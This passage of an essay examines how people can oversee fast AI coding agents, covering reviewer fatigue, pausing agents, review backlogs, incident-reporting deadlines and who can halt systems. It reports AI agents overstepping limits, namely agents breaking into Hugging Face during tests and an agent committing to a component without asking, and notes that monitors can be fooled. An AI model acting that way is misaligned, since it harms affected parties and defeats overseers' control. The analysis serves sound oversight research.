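Du and colleagues tested on a small scale whether clearer information helps human reviewers oversee their teams of coding agents. Four members of the research team who had not built the system used two versions of it, both with an AI "secretary" to help with the work. In one version, they had to make sense of the agents' tasks, reviews and rules themselves. In the other, the secretary summarised all this and raised only the decisions that needed a person.

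All four reviewers found the summaries easier to follow, but the agents kept working while the reviewers read them. Sometimes another agent with enough authority settled the matter before the reviewer answered. The reviewers could pause the agents, which gave them control but slowed the whole team to human speed. Four colleagues trying out their own group's software are weak evidence. Still, better summaries would not remove the delay they encountered, because even someone who fully understands a question can answer it too late.

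People also misjudge what they have understood. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent fault. They were about as confident when they missed defects as when they caught them. Knowing which test to run would probably have helped them more than extra time.

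Asking a person to approve every action can cause "approval fatigue". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who repeatedly click to let an agent continue stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

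Reviewers may get worse at the job over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less its operator practices, which leaves the operator least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect and that overseeing them wears people down. They propose rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and designing software that makes them stop and think at important points. They rely on other people's studies, many of them of chatbots or older automation, so it is still uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

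Many owners of AI systems have kept pace with them by limiting how long they run before a person steps in. A survey cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covered 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields, and 68% of them ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step counts as a decision cycle, their cycle ratio is ten or less, close to the leader's seven.

The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Choosing the second system, which is hardly any more accurate, would cut reviewers' work by about a quarter, presumably because its mistakes are easier to pick out. But such savings have limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian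 government, warns that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene.

### Making the system wait

If reviewers cannot keep up with an agent, a company can slow the agent down. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so at selected moments. The paper distinguishes speed, the amount of work done in a given time, from pace, how that work is spread over time. An agent might work at full speed on routine steps, then wait for a person before carrying out an important decision.

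In one example, an agent chooses an outside software component and builds on it without asking. By the time a developer looks, several other parts of the program depend on that choice, and reversing it means redoing them. Pausing just before the agent started building would have taken little time, while pausing much earlier might have come before anyone knew enough to choose well.

How much output the system loses depends almost entirely on how often it waits for review. If a reviewer takes two hours to answer and the ten-minute system waits after every step, each step takes 130 minutes and output falls by 92%. If it waits after one step in a hundred, output falls by about 11%. These figures assume that somebody is on duty. If the system sends a question on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, it loses the whole weekend.

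So the proposal depends on knowing which step in a hundred to pause. Deleting a database or sending money is easy to recognise as irreversible, but a series of small, reasonable steps that together give an agent far more access than anyone intended is much harder to recognise. Reichel and colleagues have not tested the idea. They drew it from 20 articles and essays about slowing down software work, most of which assume that people write the code, and present the timing of pauses as a question for future experiments. Competition would also put the same pressure on these pauses as on managers' approvals.

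Rosenbacke and colleagues want to slow the companies rather than the agents. They first propose that companies publish two numbers for each new generation of AI system. One is the time to build, measured from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The other is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review that it defined before starting.

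An example shows why they want both. Suppose a company finishes a new system every 90 days, and its only review team needs 120 days for each. The first review ends 120 days after its system was ready. Each review delays the next, so the second ends 150 days after its system was ready and the fourth ends 210 days after, by which time the company has finished two newer systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". The company would publish the two numbers along with a rule on which checks it must complete before taking the next major step.

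They raise most of the objections themselves. A review can finish on time and be wrong, and there is no reason that checking a system should take less time than building it. A company could start timing the building work late, or define the review to exclude whatever is hardest to explain, so they want an outside supervisor to time both. A company that commits to waiting while its rivals carry on also bears the burden alone, though everyone benefits from the added safety. They therefore ask companies only to publish at first, and leave binding rules to later contracts and laws.

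The two clocks also run in months, while an agent can do serious damage in hours. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, a backlog figure published every quarter would not have stopped them, but it might have shown earlier that the company was running tests faster than it could examine the results.

### Seventy-two hours and fifteen days

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

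| Deadline | Cycles of the ten-minute system | Actions at the average pace of the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 144 | 3,900 |
| 72 hours (New York) | 432 | 11,800 |
| 15 days (California) | 2,160 | 58,900 |

These deadlines are too long to help stop an agent, since the whole break-in at Hugging Face took under five days. But the laws require reports, and a company can halt its agents long before it files one.

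The more serious weakness is when the deadlines start. New York counts from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, and California from when it discovers one. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in one day after making the connection, well inside both limits, but its staff had seen the first signs 56 days before the disclosure. Neither deadline gives a company a reason to investigate sooner, and a company that fears the consequences of a report might even prefer not to look closely at an odd signal.

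Reports are more useful to other overseers. A reporting deadline at one company can help another detect problems sooner, as OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic do.

Courts are even slower. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that legal answers to questions about agents come slowly and after the fact. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged attacks on 16 November, 126 days after the last recovered action. The Leipzig court took 97 days to deliver its full judgment on the takeover of Prussia.

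Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that links each agent to a responsible person or company, with software that checks the agent's legal permissions every time it acts and can withdraw them. This would turn some legal rules into pre-authorised stops, and could work for a spending limit or an expired permission. Rules that depend on what is reasonable or fair are much harder to write as conditions that software can check. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice.

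### Who may say stop

Organisations often give the job of noticing problems and the power to halt them to different people. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that AI companies build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. That would help evaluators notice problems sooner, but neither company has said that any outsider could order a halt.

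An overseer can also have power and not use it fully. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures against the bank, but it never used its strongest powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler on any day in 1933. A 35-second switch would have made no difference in either case, because those who had the power to act did not want to use it.

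OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop its own models. After the September incident, it halted the training of its most capable ones. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes this as the second such pause in three months and says that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its safety requirements are slowing releases. These decisions were costly, but OpenAI made them about its own products and could decide differently next time.

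Letting monitoring software halt a job removes some of the reluctance to stop it, since software has no career or deadline to protect. Some reluctance remains because people set the software's sensitivity and can restart the job. The fund's selling program on 6 May 2010 continued after the five-second pause because nobody had given it other instructions.

Premise 5 is false as a general claim that overseers cannot speed up. It depends on routine examinations being far apart, which is no longer true where monitors run. It also depends on the alarm response time being long compared with the system's cycle. For trouble that somebody has anticipated, detection now takes minutes and the halt takes seconds, so the ten-minute system might complete one or two cycles before it stops.

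There is good evidence for the narrower claim that people cannot judge unfamiliar behaviour as fast as agents produce it, and that neither better summaries nor more approvals have changed this. People can instead decide in advance what will halt a system, have another AI model judge its behaviour, or make the system wait for their decision. Rules written in advance cover only the dangers people thought of, and a monitoring model can be fooled. Making the system wait works even when nobody foresaw the problem, but only if the company accepts slower work and the reviewer is willing to refuse.
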